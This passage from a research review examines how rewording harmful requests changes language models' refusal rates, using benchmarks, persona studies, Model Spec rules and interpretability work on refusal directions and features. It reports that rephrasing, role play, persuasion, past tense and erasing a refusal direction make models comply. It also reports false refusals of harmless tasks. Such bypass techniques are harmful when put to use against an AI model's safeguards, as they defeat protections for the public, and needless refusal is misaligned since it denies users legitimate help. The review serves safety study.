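Moving from the command to the conditional raises the threshold by 1.30, so the model refuses much less readily. Refusals of harmful requests fall from 100 to 76, and refusals of harmless ones fall from 25 to 8. The conditional therefore also helps users with innocent requests, who get a false refusal about a third as often as they do with a command.

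The shift of 1.30 is large compared with other influences on the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth found an average difference of 0.25 between system prompts that put refusing first and prompts that put answering first. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image shifted the threshold by at most 0.95 in any model. The comparison is rough because the requests and models differ and the 1.30 comes from a single small model.

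Discrimination (d′) also seems to fall, from 3.25 for the command to 2.08 for the conditional, but this is much less certain. The model refused all 100 harmful commands, and the correction strongly affects d′ when the score is perfect. If it had refused 98, d′ for the command would have been 2.63. The command's threshold would have been −0.65, still far lower than the conditional's. The change in threshold is roughly five times its standard error (slightly less), and the change in d′ is about twice its standard error.

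None of the other seven forms has a perfect score. Their thresholds range from −0.72 to 0.34, and each is uncertain by only about 0.25 either way. Their d′ values range from 1.88 to 2.64, but each is uncertain by about 0.5, so most of these differences could be noise. One comparison does suggest a real loss of discrimination. Gemma 2 2B refused 8 harmless requests in both the passive question and the conditional, but it answered 10 harmful requests in the passive and 24 in the conditional. A more permissive threshold would also have reduced false refusals, so it can't by itself explain the 14 extra harmful answers.

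The evidence for Gemma 2 2B thus suggests a large shift in threshold, probably with a smaller loss of discrimination. However, the "harmful refused" column includes every harmful request that did not get a harmful answer, even a conditional that drew a harmless general reply. The true number of refusals may therefore be lower than 76. If so, the model was even more permissive with conditionals than the table suggests, and its refusals separated harmful from harmless requests less well.

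### Commands on everyday subjects

A low threshold for commands could mean that the model treats an imperative verb as suspicious in itself. Klerings and colleagues checked this with 60 commands from No Robots, a collection of everyday requests. They gave three models ten tries at each and compared the average refusal rates with those for the benchmark's commands:

| Model | Harmful commands | Harmless commands on similar subjects | Everyday commands |
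|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 35% | 0% |
| Apertus 8B | 94% | 20% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Models almost never refuse everyday commands such as "Summarise this letter". The command form matters only when the subject already looks risky, as we would expect if form and apparent harm both push a model towards refusal but neither is enough alone. Steering experiments in which the same researchers strengthened a signal for commands inside Gemma 2 2B support this reading. However, the control tested everyday requests only as commands, and refusals were so close to zero that other forms could hardly have reduced them further.

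For the riskier subjects, a test that uses only commands shows a model at or near its most cautious. Commands also became less common in the ChatGPT conversations that Šekrst and Karlić studied, falling from 34% of requests in 2023 to 28% in 2025.

### Does the conditional ask for less?

Arguably, a conditional invites a general answer and the models were right to give one. WildGuard's standard partly addresses this, because a harmless overview would not have counted as compliance. But a yes-or-no label can't distinguish a sketchy harmful answer from a detailed one. If the models would have answered commands in more detail, had they complied, the measured gap in compliance overstates the difference in danger.

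*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested the objection more directly on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three other benchmarks and prepared three versions of each. The blunt version stated the aim outright, the direct version stated it plainly, and the indirect version only implied it. Two language models and two human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight tries. The model answered 1.9% of the blunt versions, 11.0% of the direct ones and 52.6% of the indirect ones.

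The model refused 344 of the requests every time they were worded bluntly but answered them in a softer version. Karne had two independent graders assess each of these answers as a reply to the original request. For 297 of the 344 (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Most of the softened requests therefore produced the kind of content the original asked for, so the model was not merely answering a milder question. It may have been doing so for some of the other 47.

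Karne's versions differ in how explicitly they state the harm, and an indirect version can use different vocabulary as well as a hypothetical construction. The result therefore doesn't confirm the figures for the conditional. It does show that a model from 2026 can be highly sensitive to wording on requests outside JBB-Behaviors. Klerings and colleagues could not show whether the effect extends to other requests, because they used the same 100 as the 2024 study.

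Klerings and colleagues cut replies off after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. As explained earlier, a limit like this can make questions look safer than they are, so the true gaps may be wider than the published ones.

### Newer commercial models

The 16 models are all open, and none is among the most capable systems. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three commercial models that were leading ones at the time, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They wrote 60 requests about harms familiar in West Africa, such as online fraud and tampering with utility meters. Each request appeared in English and in Hausa, a language of the region, and in versions about the present, the past and the future. A fourth version mixed past and future. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies. The compliance rates in English were:

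| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 83% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 92% | 58% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60% | 85% | 43% |

Past-tense requests were the riskiest and future-tense requests the safest for all three models, and the order was the same in Hausa. This comparison doesn't mix mood with tense, because the present-tense version already has the form "How to ...". The future-tense questions no longer raise compliance, which fits the suspicion that their effect in 2024 came largely from being questions.

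However, Said and Sani also added phrases such as "5 years ago" and "10 years in the future" to the requests. One of their examples of the past version has such a phrase but keeps its verb in the present tense, so the results concern the time the user mentions more than the grammar of the verb. A distant date also gives the model a better reason to treat the question as history. Even so, the most common kind of unsafe reply gave usable instructions, presented as a look back at the past.

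The high rates for the present version should be interpreted with some caution. Several of the requests were fairly mild, such as how to cheat in an exam, and a model may treat these differently from requests about weapons. The judge also made mistakes. Two human experts labelled 270 of the replies and agreed with the judge on 87% of them. In most of the disagreements, the judge had missed something harmful, so the rates are probably too low overall. Said and Sani do not report whether the judge missed more harmful replies in one time frame than in another.

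Developers have since replaced all three models. By November 2026, Gupta and Tanwisuth were testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but they varied the system prompt, not the form of the request. The results for GPT-5.1 and its rivals show that the weakness was still present at least a year after the models of 2024, but they may not hold for the current generation.

### Other languages

Klerings and colleagues tested only English, but languages mark requests differently. Korean, for instance, has an elaborate system of polite verb forms. Kim tested three Qwen3 models on 52 harmful Korean requests, comparing a neutral version of each with polite, indirect and other versions. When the models could only reply in text, Kim found no unsafe replies to any version.

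When the models could also use tools, differences appeared, but they were small for the two versions closest to a change in grammatical form. Out of 156 runs per version, Qwen3 32B took unsafe actions in eight with the neutral request (about 5%), four with the indirect one (3%) and three with the polite one (2%). Qwen3 8B showed the opposite pattern, with no unsafe runs for the neutral request and three for each of the other two.

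This counter-evidence is limited because Kim's cues came before the neutral request and left its grammar unchanged, so no command became a question or a conditional. The scoring of text replies also relied on a list of typical phrases for complying and refusing, so it could miss a harmful reply that used other wording.

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compared questions such as "May I do this?" with statements such as "I will do this" in five models that take both images and text. In the pooled results, the rate of unsafe replies did not differ significantly between the two forms, although replies to the statements were less useful by nearly 5 percentage points. Neither form asks for instructions. A model can safely answer the question with "No", but it needs to try to dissuade a user who makes the statement. The finding suggests that switching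 between question and statement need not affect safety when the user wants approval, but it does not show whether Japanese requests for harmful instructions follow the pattern found in English.

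## Stories, hypotheticals and assigned roles

Framing a request as a story, a hypothetical or an assigned role can add a speaker, a purpose or some distance between the answer and any real action. But the user may still get the same usable instructions as from a plain command.

A story attributes words to a character and gives the text a purpose, usually to entertain. When a traveller in a story uses a trick to open her suitcase, the trick only has to sound plausible. But if it also works, a reader can use it on a real suitcase.

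Phrasing a request as a hypothetical, such as "Imagine an airport where every luggage key has vanished", suggests that nobody is about to act on the answer. Part of the answer may apply only to the imagined airport, such as whose suitcase the staff should open first. But the imagined locks work like real ones, so a method for opening them would work on real luggage too.

A role can describe either the model or the user. "You are a locksmith who teaches beginners" sets the tone and level of detail of the reply, but gives no information about the person asking. "I am a locksmith, and a customer has lost her key" is a claim about the user. If it is true, it is a good reason to help, but anyone can type it and the model usually can't check it.

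One way to tell whether a story, hypothetical or assigned role is being used harmfully is to remove the characters, setting and assumed voice from the reply and see what remains. A good scene may leave only a line such as "she worked at the zip until it gave". If a complete method remains, the framing has not made the reply less useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

### Role play and questions in SORRY-Bench

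Six of the 20 rewordings in SORRY-Bench are writing styles: questions, slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, misspellings and role play. The other 14 are five persuasion techniques, four codes or ciphers such as Morse, and translations into five languages. None of the writing styles is a hypothetical, and only role play resembles fiction.

Xie and colleagues report the fulfilment rate, which is the share of requests that receive substantial, directly helpful content, whatever the tone of the reply.

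They tested eight models on the rewordings. Each figure in the table is the rate for plain commands plus their published difference, so it may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Plain command | Question | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 34% | 43% |
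| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 27% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 54% | 97% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 57% | 96% |

Role play had a large effect on the last three models. Two of these, Mistral 7B and OpenChat 3.5, already fulfilled two thirds of the plain commands, and with role play they fulfilled nearly all. For the other five models, the change ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 8. With 440 requests, a difference below about 6 points could easily be chance if one treats the two versions as separate samples, and only the 8-point rise for Llama 3 70B is larger than that.

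The results in the question column seem to conflict with the finding that questions raise compliance. Three models fulfilled 8 to 13 points fewer requests when they were phrased as questions, and the other five hardly changed. This may be because the two studies used different kinds of question. Xie and colleagues' example begins "Can you teach me how to", which explicitly asks the model for help, whereas Klerings and colleagues asked how people do something. In the Klerings experiment, Gemma 2 2B treated the explicit request "I would like to know how to" much like a command, and a question that explicitly asks for help may have a similar effect.

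### An audit of newer models

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, applied all 20 rewordings to 17 systems. Nine were separate models, and the other eight were four sizes of Qwen3, each with written reasoning switched on and off. The researchers took one reply per prompt and scored it with SORRY-Bench's judge, a small Mistral model that Xie and colleagues had trained on human labels. For the plain commands, they also had a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, label each reply safe or unsafe.

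The table gives the results for seven of the models. The second column comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other three from SORRY-Bench's judge.

| Model | Plain, rated unsafe | Plain, fulfilled | Writing styles, average | Persuasion, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.4% | 17.0% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.8% | 18.2% | 19.9% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23.2% | 23.6% | 47.9% |
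| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.7% | 13.1% | 24.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 12.3% | 28.2% | 34.2% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.3% | 33.6% | 39.0% | 88.0% |
| VibeThinker 1.5B | 53.6% | 83.0% | 87.7% | 97.1% |

For the three commercial models, which are no longer their developers' newest, the average across writing styles was within 2.3 points of the rate for plain commands. Latif and colleagues caution that the plain-command runs may have used different settings for generating or judging replies. Differences this small are therefore weak evidence of an effect in either direction. For the small open models, the average was 5 to 11 points higher than the rate for plain commands.

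GPT-5.5's figures also reflect more than the model's own decisions. On the plain commands, it returned an empty reply to 54 of the 440 requests and the provider blocked another 37, so about a fifth of the requests produced no text to judge.

### What the averages hide

An average over six styles can hide a large effect from one of them. In the 2024 results, Mistral 7B's average fulfilment rate was only 4 points above its rate for plain commands. Role play raised fulfilment by 30 points, but questions lowered it by 13 and slang by 11.

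Latif and colleagues give no separate figure for role play, but their results limit how high it could be. GPT-5.5's highest fulfilment rate under any of the 20 rewordings was 26%, for slang, so its rate for role play was at most 26%. The five writing styles other than slang, including role play, must have averaged about 18%, close to the 17% for plain commands. The two Claude models had their highest rates, 58% and 59%, under a persuasion technique, so the upper limit on role play is much looser for them. If the five styles other than role play had no effect on Claude Sonnet 5, role play could have raised fulfilment from 18% to 28% and the average for all six styles would still be 19.9%.

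Averaging over all 20 rewordings hides even more. Claude Sonnet 5's average fulfilment rate was 19.7%, only 1.5 points above its rate for plain commands, although persuasion had more than doubled that rate. Ciphers (0.8%) and translations (9.1%) brought the average down. As Latif and colleagues point out, a low rate for a cipher may mean only that the model failed to decode the message or to answer in code, so it isn't evidence of a refusal.

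### Why the two judges disagree

SORRY-Bench's judge found that Claude Opus 4.8 had fulfilled 23.2% of the plain commands, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated only 5.5% of Opus's replies unsafe. The two judges apply different standards, and a reply can fulfil a request without being unsafe, especially on some of SORRY-Bench's milder topics. Five of the 44 topics, with 50 requests in total, concern advice that might call for a qualified professional, such as legal advice. A model that fulfilled only those 50 requests would have a fulfilment rate of 11%.

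The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has the lowest fulfilment rate in the table for plain commands, but Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a larger share of Qwen's replies unsafe than it did for any of the three commercial models. Latif and colleagues warn against comparing absolute rates across judges and against treating the lower figure as a minimum for the true harm.

Only SORRY-Bench's judge scored the reworded requests, so the 45% for Claude Sonnet 5 under persuasion is not a rate of dangerous replies, which could be much lower. Xie and colleagues labelled replies by hand and found that persuasive requests sometimes drew a bulleted list that looked like help but didn't resolve the request. A judge that counted such lists as fulfilment would exaggerate the effect of persuasion. Judges may also score a reply differently when it is written as a scene, which would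 distort any test of fictional framing.

### A reason adds content

The persuasion techniques include appeals to logic, evidence or authority, and misrepresentation, in which the user misdescribes the situation. For the suitcase, an appeal to logic might be: "Travellers who know how luggage locks fail buy better ones. Explain how to open a locked suitcase without the key." This puts a claim about the world before the original command, and the claim may be true and may bear on whether to answer.

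Responding to a user's stated reasons is different from responding to grammar. People consider reasons too, and a colleague who explains why she needs something often deserves a different answer from a stranger who doesn't. A model that ignored every stated reason would be insensitive to form, but it would also refuse many users who had told the truth.

However, a made-up reason does not make the same instructions less dangerous. Whether a model gave a reason too much weight depends on what its reply contains. A persuasive rewording may also ask for less than the command did, such as an overview for a safety course. The high fulfilment rates do not show whether a model gave only such an overview or everything the command asked for.

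Models differ in how they respond to reasons. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o fulfilled an average of about 90% of requests across the five techniques, up from 30% for plain commands. GPT-5.5 averaged 17.0% in the later audit, the same as its rate for plain commands. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 more than doubled, and those for the small open models in the table all exceeded 80%. Training can reduce the effect. After Latif and colleagues retrained VibeThinker 3B for safety, its highest rate under any rewording fell from 59% to 23%.

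### Roles for the model and for the user

Assigned roles can also cause false refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) told 16 open models to adopt one of 15 personas, which differed in race, gender, religion or disability, and then gave them harmless tasks. On average, models with a persona refused 1.4% of requests to decide whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% of requests to rate a text's politeness and 14.7% of requests to rate a text's offensiveness.

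For comparison, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also ran the offensiveness task prompts without a persona. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 17% of the prompts with a persona and none without. Personas raised the refusal rate by 14 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and by 13 in Gemma 2 9B. Llama 2 13B refused 87% with a persona but about 75% without one, so the task itself accounted for most of its refusals.

Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for the persona of a Black person, 12.3% for a white person and 4.3% for a man. The high rates for both racial groups suggest that mentioning race may itself have increased refusals. Several newer models, including Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.2 3B, almost never refused, whatever the persona. Overall, the choice of model and task affected refusals more than the persona did, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work had probably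 overestimated the effect of personas.

Their method counts any reply that opens with a phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal, including replies that decline to adopt the persona. A model that won't guess how a Black person would rate a joke may be avoiding a stereotype rather than treating the rating task as harmful. The user still gets no answer, but the persona adds a second demand to the task, and the model may be refusing that demand.

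*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that roles make little difference. It used system prompts that described the user and left the request unchanged. Some descriptions, such as an assistant at a children's homework club, should make a model more cautious. Others, such as a certified sex-education teacher preparing material for adults, should make it more willing to answer.

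Guo and colleagues wanted to train Qwen3 8B to predict when a role would change its decision, which required examples of such changes. They found that refusals were highly stable across the system prompts, and that roles extremely rarely turned an answer into a refusal. They attribute this to safety training, which tends to make a model refuse almost every adversarial request with or without the role. The rarity of new refusals does not show how often a role turned a refusal into an answer, which is the more dangerous change.

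Other framings can still change how Qwen3 8B responds. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, the same model with its reasoning switched on fulfilled 59% of the plain commands, 62% of the requests in the six writing styles and 97% of the persuasive ones. The difference between the two studies could be because a persuasive rewording ties a reason to the request itself, whereas a role in a system prompt describes the user. But the studies also used different requests and different measures of refusal. A proper comparison would put the same requests in both forms.

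### Developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, has addressed users' stated purposes since its first version in 2024. In an example from OpenAI's *introducing the model spec*, the model should not list effective shoplifting methods, but when a user who runs a small shop asks which popular methods to look out for, it should describe them rather than refuse.

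The shopkeeper gives a purpose but also asks for different information. Recognising a theft usually takes less detail than committing one. OpenAI acknowledged that a thief could still misuse the advice, and treated this as human misuse, subject to its usage policies. That position is easier to defend for shoplifting than for a crime that could kill many people, because suspending the user's account after such a crime would do little to repair the damage.

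A fictional frame can also make a request less acceptable. According to Xie and colleagues, the first Model Spec allowed models to discuss adult topics but not to write erotica. Consistent with this, GPT-4o answered most of their requests for advice on adult topics and refused every request to generate sexually explicit content. The rule applied to the text itself, whether or not a reader could use it to cause harm.

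In 2025, OpenAI announced a revised Model Spec that ruled out detailed harmful instructions but left difficult ideas open to discussion. This distinction suits hypotheticals well because a model can discuss whether airport staff would be right to open every suitcase without explaining how to get past a lock.

The October 2026 version relies more on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two parts of the update that are relevant to framing: models should consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform their understanding of what a user intends.

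These two principles can conflict. If a user has spent weeks on a novel with the model's help, that context is good evidence that the next scene is for the novel. But if the scene contains a working method, a foreseeable consequence is that anyone who later reads it can use the method.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For fiction, a difficult case would be a thriller whose plot depends on the reader believing every technical step.

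Other rules name framings explicitly. The system prompt that Latif and colleagues used in their safety training tells the model to refuse help with listed harms even in hypothetical, fictional, educational or role-play framings "meant to elicit such help". The decision then depends on the user's motive, which the model can only guess. Their scale for grading replies avoids this problem by giving the safest grade to a reply that refuses or has no substantive harmful content, and the worst to one that provides complete, usable help. A fictional scene without a working method would therefore get the safest grade, whatever the user's motive.

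### Judging what the answer would enable

The case for judging the reply can be put as a comparison. Suppose that a share p of the people who send a certain request would misuse a working method. Let b be the benefit of the method to each of the others, and h the harm that each misuser would do with it. Including the method does more good than harm only if

(1 − p) × b > p × h.

A frame can change p and b, but not h. If one sender in a thousand would misuse the method, the benefit to each of the others must exceed about a thousandth of the harm. For opening a suitcase, the harm is slight, so the required benefit is small and the model can answer the request in any form. For a method that could cause serious injury, the required benefit is much larger, and a story rarely provides it because the scene usually works without the method. The model can still write the scene and leave the method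 vague. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which scores the reply instead of the choice to refuse, allows this kind of answer.

A claimed profession is harder to assess. A real locksmith would benefit from exact instructions, so b is larger. The claim also lowers p at first, since most people who say they are locksmiths probably are. But once people learn that the claim gets results, those who want to misuse the answer will make it too, and p will rise. Evidence that is harder to fake, such as an operator's confirmation that all users are trained locksmiths, deserves more weight than the user's own claim.

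One objection to this approach is that the model must work out which details would be useful outside the story, which can require more expertise than recognising a dangerous topic. Refusing by topic is cruder but easier, and for the gravest harms a developer may prefer a firm boundary that leaves no room for misjudgment. However, a model that refuses by topic will also refuse some novelists and historians who needed nothing dangerous.

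The comparison also fits some harms badly, because in hate speech or harassment the text itself can do the damage. A frame can legitimately change the meaning of such text. An insult in a novel helps characterize the person who says it, while the same words sent to a real person are abuse. In 1,040 matched pairs from *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, presenting harmful requests as software operations reduced refusals by 11 to 40 points in three models, but refusals of hate speech remained high. A request for hateful text still has to describe that text, so its harm is harder to hide behind a frame. However, a model that reacts to the insult alone will also refuse to write a villain's lines for a novelist.

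## Inside the model: recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model that refuses a harmful command but answers the matching question may have missed the harm in the question, or recognised it and answered anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish between these explanations. A model that missed the harm needs more or better safety data, while one that recognised it needs a better link between recognition and refusal. Researchers examine the model's activations to find out which explanation is correct.

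### The refusal direction

For each token of a prompt, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each list can be treated as a point in space, so researchers can find the direction from the points for one kind of prompt to the points for another.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the activations of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

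r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

If each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the difference, r, would be (4, 0). The second entry of r is 0 because the second number has the same average in both groups.

They calculated this difference at every layer, for each of the formatting tokens that come between the user's instruction and the model's reply. From these candidates they chose the vector that best controlled refusal on a further set of prompts while changing other behaviour as little as possible. They then changed activations in two ways:

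adding the direction: x′ = x + r

erasing the direction: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where x is an activation and r̂ is r scaled to length one. In the two-number example, adding r moves a harmless prompt from (1, 3) to (5, 3), and erasing the direction moves a harmful prompt from (5, 3) to (0, 3).

In all 13 models, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing this one direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

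Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes internal features shared by different kinds of refusal from features specific to one kind. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for the origin of the refusal direction in Olmo 3 7B by making the same comparison before and after post-training. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, where 1 means identical. The similarity for unrelated directions with similar statistics rarely exceeded 0.07, so the base model had a weak precursor, but post-training built most of the refusal direction. The examples used in post-training could therefore have influenced which properties of a prompt activate it.

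The method of Arditi and colleagues cannot show whether the difference between the averages represents harm, refusal or a mixture of both, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with formatting tokens. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the formatting tokens were missing.

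At the end of the instruction, the model's activations for harmful instructions it accepted were closer to those for other harmful instructions, and its activations for harmless instructions it refused were closer to those for other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the accepted harmful instructions instead resembled accepted harmless ones, and the refused harmless instructions resembled refused harmful ones. The activations therefore seemed to reflect harm at the end of the instruction and the model's coming decision at the end of the prompt.

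The longer account of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* considers another explanation. The last position might also represent harm, and the model might accept a harmful instruction because that representation is wrong. Clustering can't rule this out, so the researchers used steering, which means changing activations and observing the effect on the model's output.

Zhao and colleagues computed one direction for harm at the end of the instruction and another for refusal at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers could not use refusals to show that the two directions had different roles. They therefore asked the model whether a request, such as a user's wish to make a cake, could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm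 and "No" if it could not.

For the cake request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The refusal direction is unlikely to have had no effect, because for harmful requests it changed the normal answer from "Certainly" to "No". If it had represented harm, it should have reinforced "Certainly".

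However, "No" could be an answer to the question here rather than a refusal. In reply to this objection, Zhao confirmed that the experiment counted "No" answers and suggested that fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse with such words. The refusal direction may therefore promote negative words in general as well as the decision not to help.

Newer models show a similar division between positions. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) inserted a single harm-related word into prompts and measured how much it raised the refusal rate. The change in activations at the word itself was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal (correlation of about 0.2). Just before the reply, a component shared across different words predicted refusal much better (correlation of 0.65).

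However, readings taken at the end of an instruction can mislead when grammatical form varies. Commands usually end with a full stop and questions with a question mark, so an apparent difference in harm between the two could be due to punctuation.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal) lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. This would explain how a model could recognise a harmful request and still answer it. *HARC* (2026), by contrast, describes jailbreaks as suppressing both signals before the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues used persuasion, fixed templates and strings of added characters, so we would need a separate test to learn whether changing a request's grammar works the same way.

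### A probe for harm in eight forms

Klerings and colleagues ran such a test with the probe described earlier, which checks whether a prompt's activations lie closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. They trained it on the command versions of 70% of the requests, then tested it on the remaining 30% in the command form and the seven others. If the model represented harm differently in questions, a probe trained on commands should have done worse on questions.

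Accuracy stayed near 70% in every form, while the rate of harmful answers varied widely. Klerings and colleagues concluded that the models still recognised harm and that something else stopped them from refusing.

An accuracy of 70%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, shows that some information about harm carries over from commands to other forms. The probe can't have relied on topic alone, because the harmless requests cover subjects close to those of the harmful ones. Its training data also didn't include the test requests in any form.

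But the probe misclassified three in ten prompts. Gemma 2 2B itself did better, judging by the counts given earlier. Between 83% and 91% of its replies were appropriate, depending on the form of the request, meaning that it answered a harmless request or gave no harmful answer to a harmful one. The model evidently has information about harm that this kind of probe misses, and that information might be more sensitive to form.

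The probe's errors also make it hard to explain individual failures, such as the 24 harmful conditionals that Gemma 2 2B answered. If the probe classified them as harmful, that would be good evidence that the model recognised the harm and answered anyway. If they were mostly among the probe's errors, the model may have failed to recognise the harm. Klerings and colleagues report only the probe's overall accuracy, not how it classified these 24 requests.

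A probe can be equally accurate on commands and conditionals even if the harm signal differs between them. For example, a probe that correctly classifies 70% of harmful commands and 70% of harmless ones is 70% accurate. If the conditional form weakened the harm signal in every request, the probe might correctly classify 50% of harmful conditionals and 90% of harmless ones. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, its accuracy would still be 70%, although it would now miss half the harmful ones. Reporting the two rates separately, or the average score for each form, would show the change.

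The test could also miss small changes. With 60 test prompts in each form, an accuracy of 70% from a single run has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, though Klerings and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by repeating the test with different splits of the data.

Another of their experiments suggests that form does affect how models represent harmful requests. They tested two models trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's activations when it represents something harmful. Harmful commands reliably triggered the defence, but the other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. If the models had represented harm identically in all eight forms, the defence should have reacted to all of them. Since the models still mostly refused the other forms, they seem unlikely to have missed the harm in questions and conditionals completely, but they may have represented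 it more weakly or differently.

### Searching for features that respond to form

Klerings and colleagues next looked for a signal related to form that influences refusal. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break an activation down into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder has a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them:

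x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of a feature and each f is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features on any given prompt. One feature might be active on mentions of luggage and another on polite requests. A language model writes a short label for each feature by looking at the text on which it is active.

To find features that affect refusal, they adapted a method from Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. It starts with the refusal signal R, the strength of the refusal direction in the middle layers. For each feature in an earlier layer, the method calculates how much R would rise if the feature became slightly stronger:

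effect of feature i = dᵢ · ∇R,

where ∇R, the gradient, is the direction in which a small change to the earlier activation raises R fastest.

Lee, Breck and Arditi had applied the method to individual prompts that Gemma 2 2B answered but nearly refused. The features they found mostly concerned harm. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top feature was about sexual content. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, one of the top features was about scams. Strengthening these features made the model refuse, and its refusals mentioned the same themes.

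Klerings and colleagues instead averaged the effect over many harmful conditionals that the same model had answered. They then kept only the features that were more active on commands than on conditionals in a separate collection of sentences. From the 50 highest-ranked features in each of the first five layers, they picked those whose labels mentioned grammar or phrasing.

This procedure can find features of form that affect refusal, but it can't show that form matters more than content, because the researchers selected for form. They also took their comparison sentences from different sources, with commands from the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory* and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles, and conditionals from another collection of texts. Some features may therefore have passed the filter because of differences in genre.

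Gradients can also mislead. A related method tested in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gave high ranks to Gemma features for creativity and programming syntax, which are unrelated to harm or refusal. A highly ranked feature is only a candidate until steering shows that it changes what the model does.

### Strengthening and weakening the command feature

The feature with the strongest effect had the label "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands". Klerings and colleagues strengthened it at every token of the prompts that were not commands. Across all seven forms, Gemma 2 2B had given harmful answers to 97 of these prompts, and after the change it refused all 97. Three random features at the same strength produced refusals in 18% of cases on average.

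Strengthening the feature had less effect on harmless requests. The model then refused between 49% and 66% of those it had previously answered, depending on the request's grammatical form.

Weakening the feature in commands had a much smaller effect. Klerings and colleagues report that the model then replied to 23% of the harmful commands without giving harmful information, and gave harmful answers to only 8%. In one case, when asked for a blog post in favour of killing everyone over fifty, it wrote about how much the world would lose without them. It also answered nine of the 25 harmless commands it had previously refused.

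They repeated the search in two larger models and found features with similar effects. In the table, the columns for answers turned into refusals show the effect of strengthening the feature, and those for refusals turned into answers show the effect of weakening it.

| Model | Label of the feature | Harmful answers turned into refusals | Harmless answers turned into refusals | Refused harmful commands turned into answers | Refused harmless commands turned into answers |
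|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Imperative verbs and commands | 100% | 55% | 8% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 97% | 58% | 23% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Getting guidance or instructions | 98% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

These results are good evidence that the features can cause refusals. They don't show how much the features contribute to the normal difference in refusals between commands and conditionals, because the steering was far stronger than anything an ordinary prompt would produce. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 1.5 times the feature's maximum activation at every token, whereas an ordinary command might activate the feature strongly only at its verb. A more informative experiment would set the feature's activation in each conditional to its level in the matching command and count how many refusals return.

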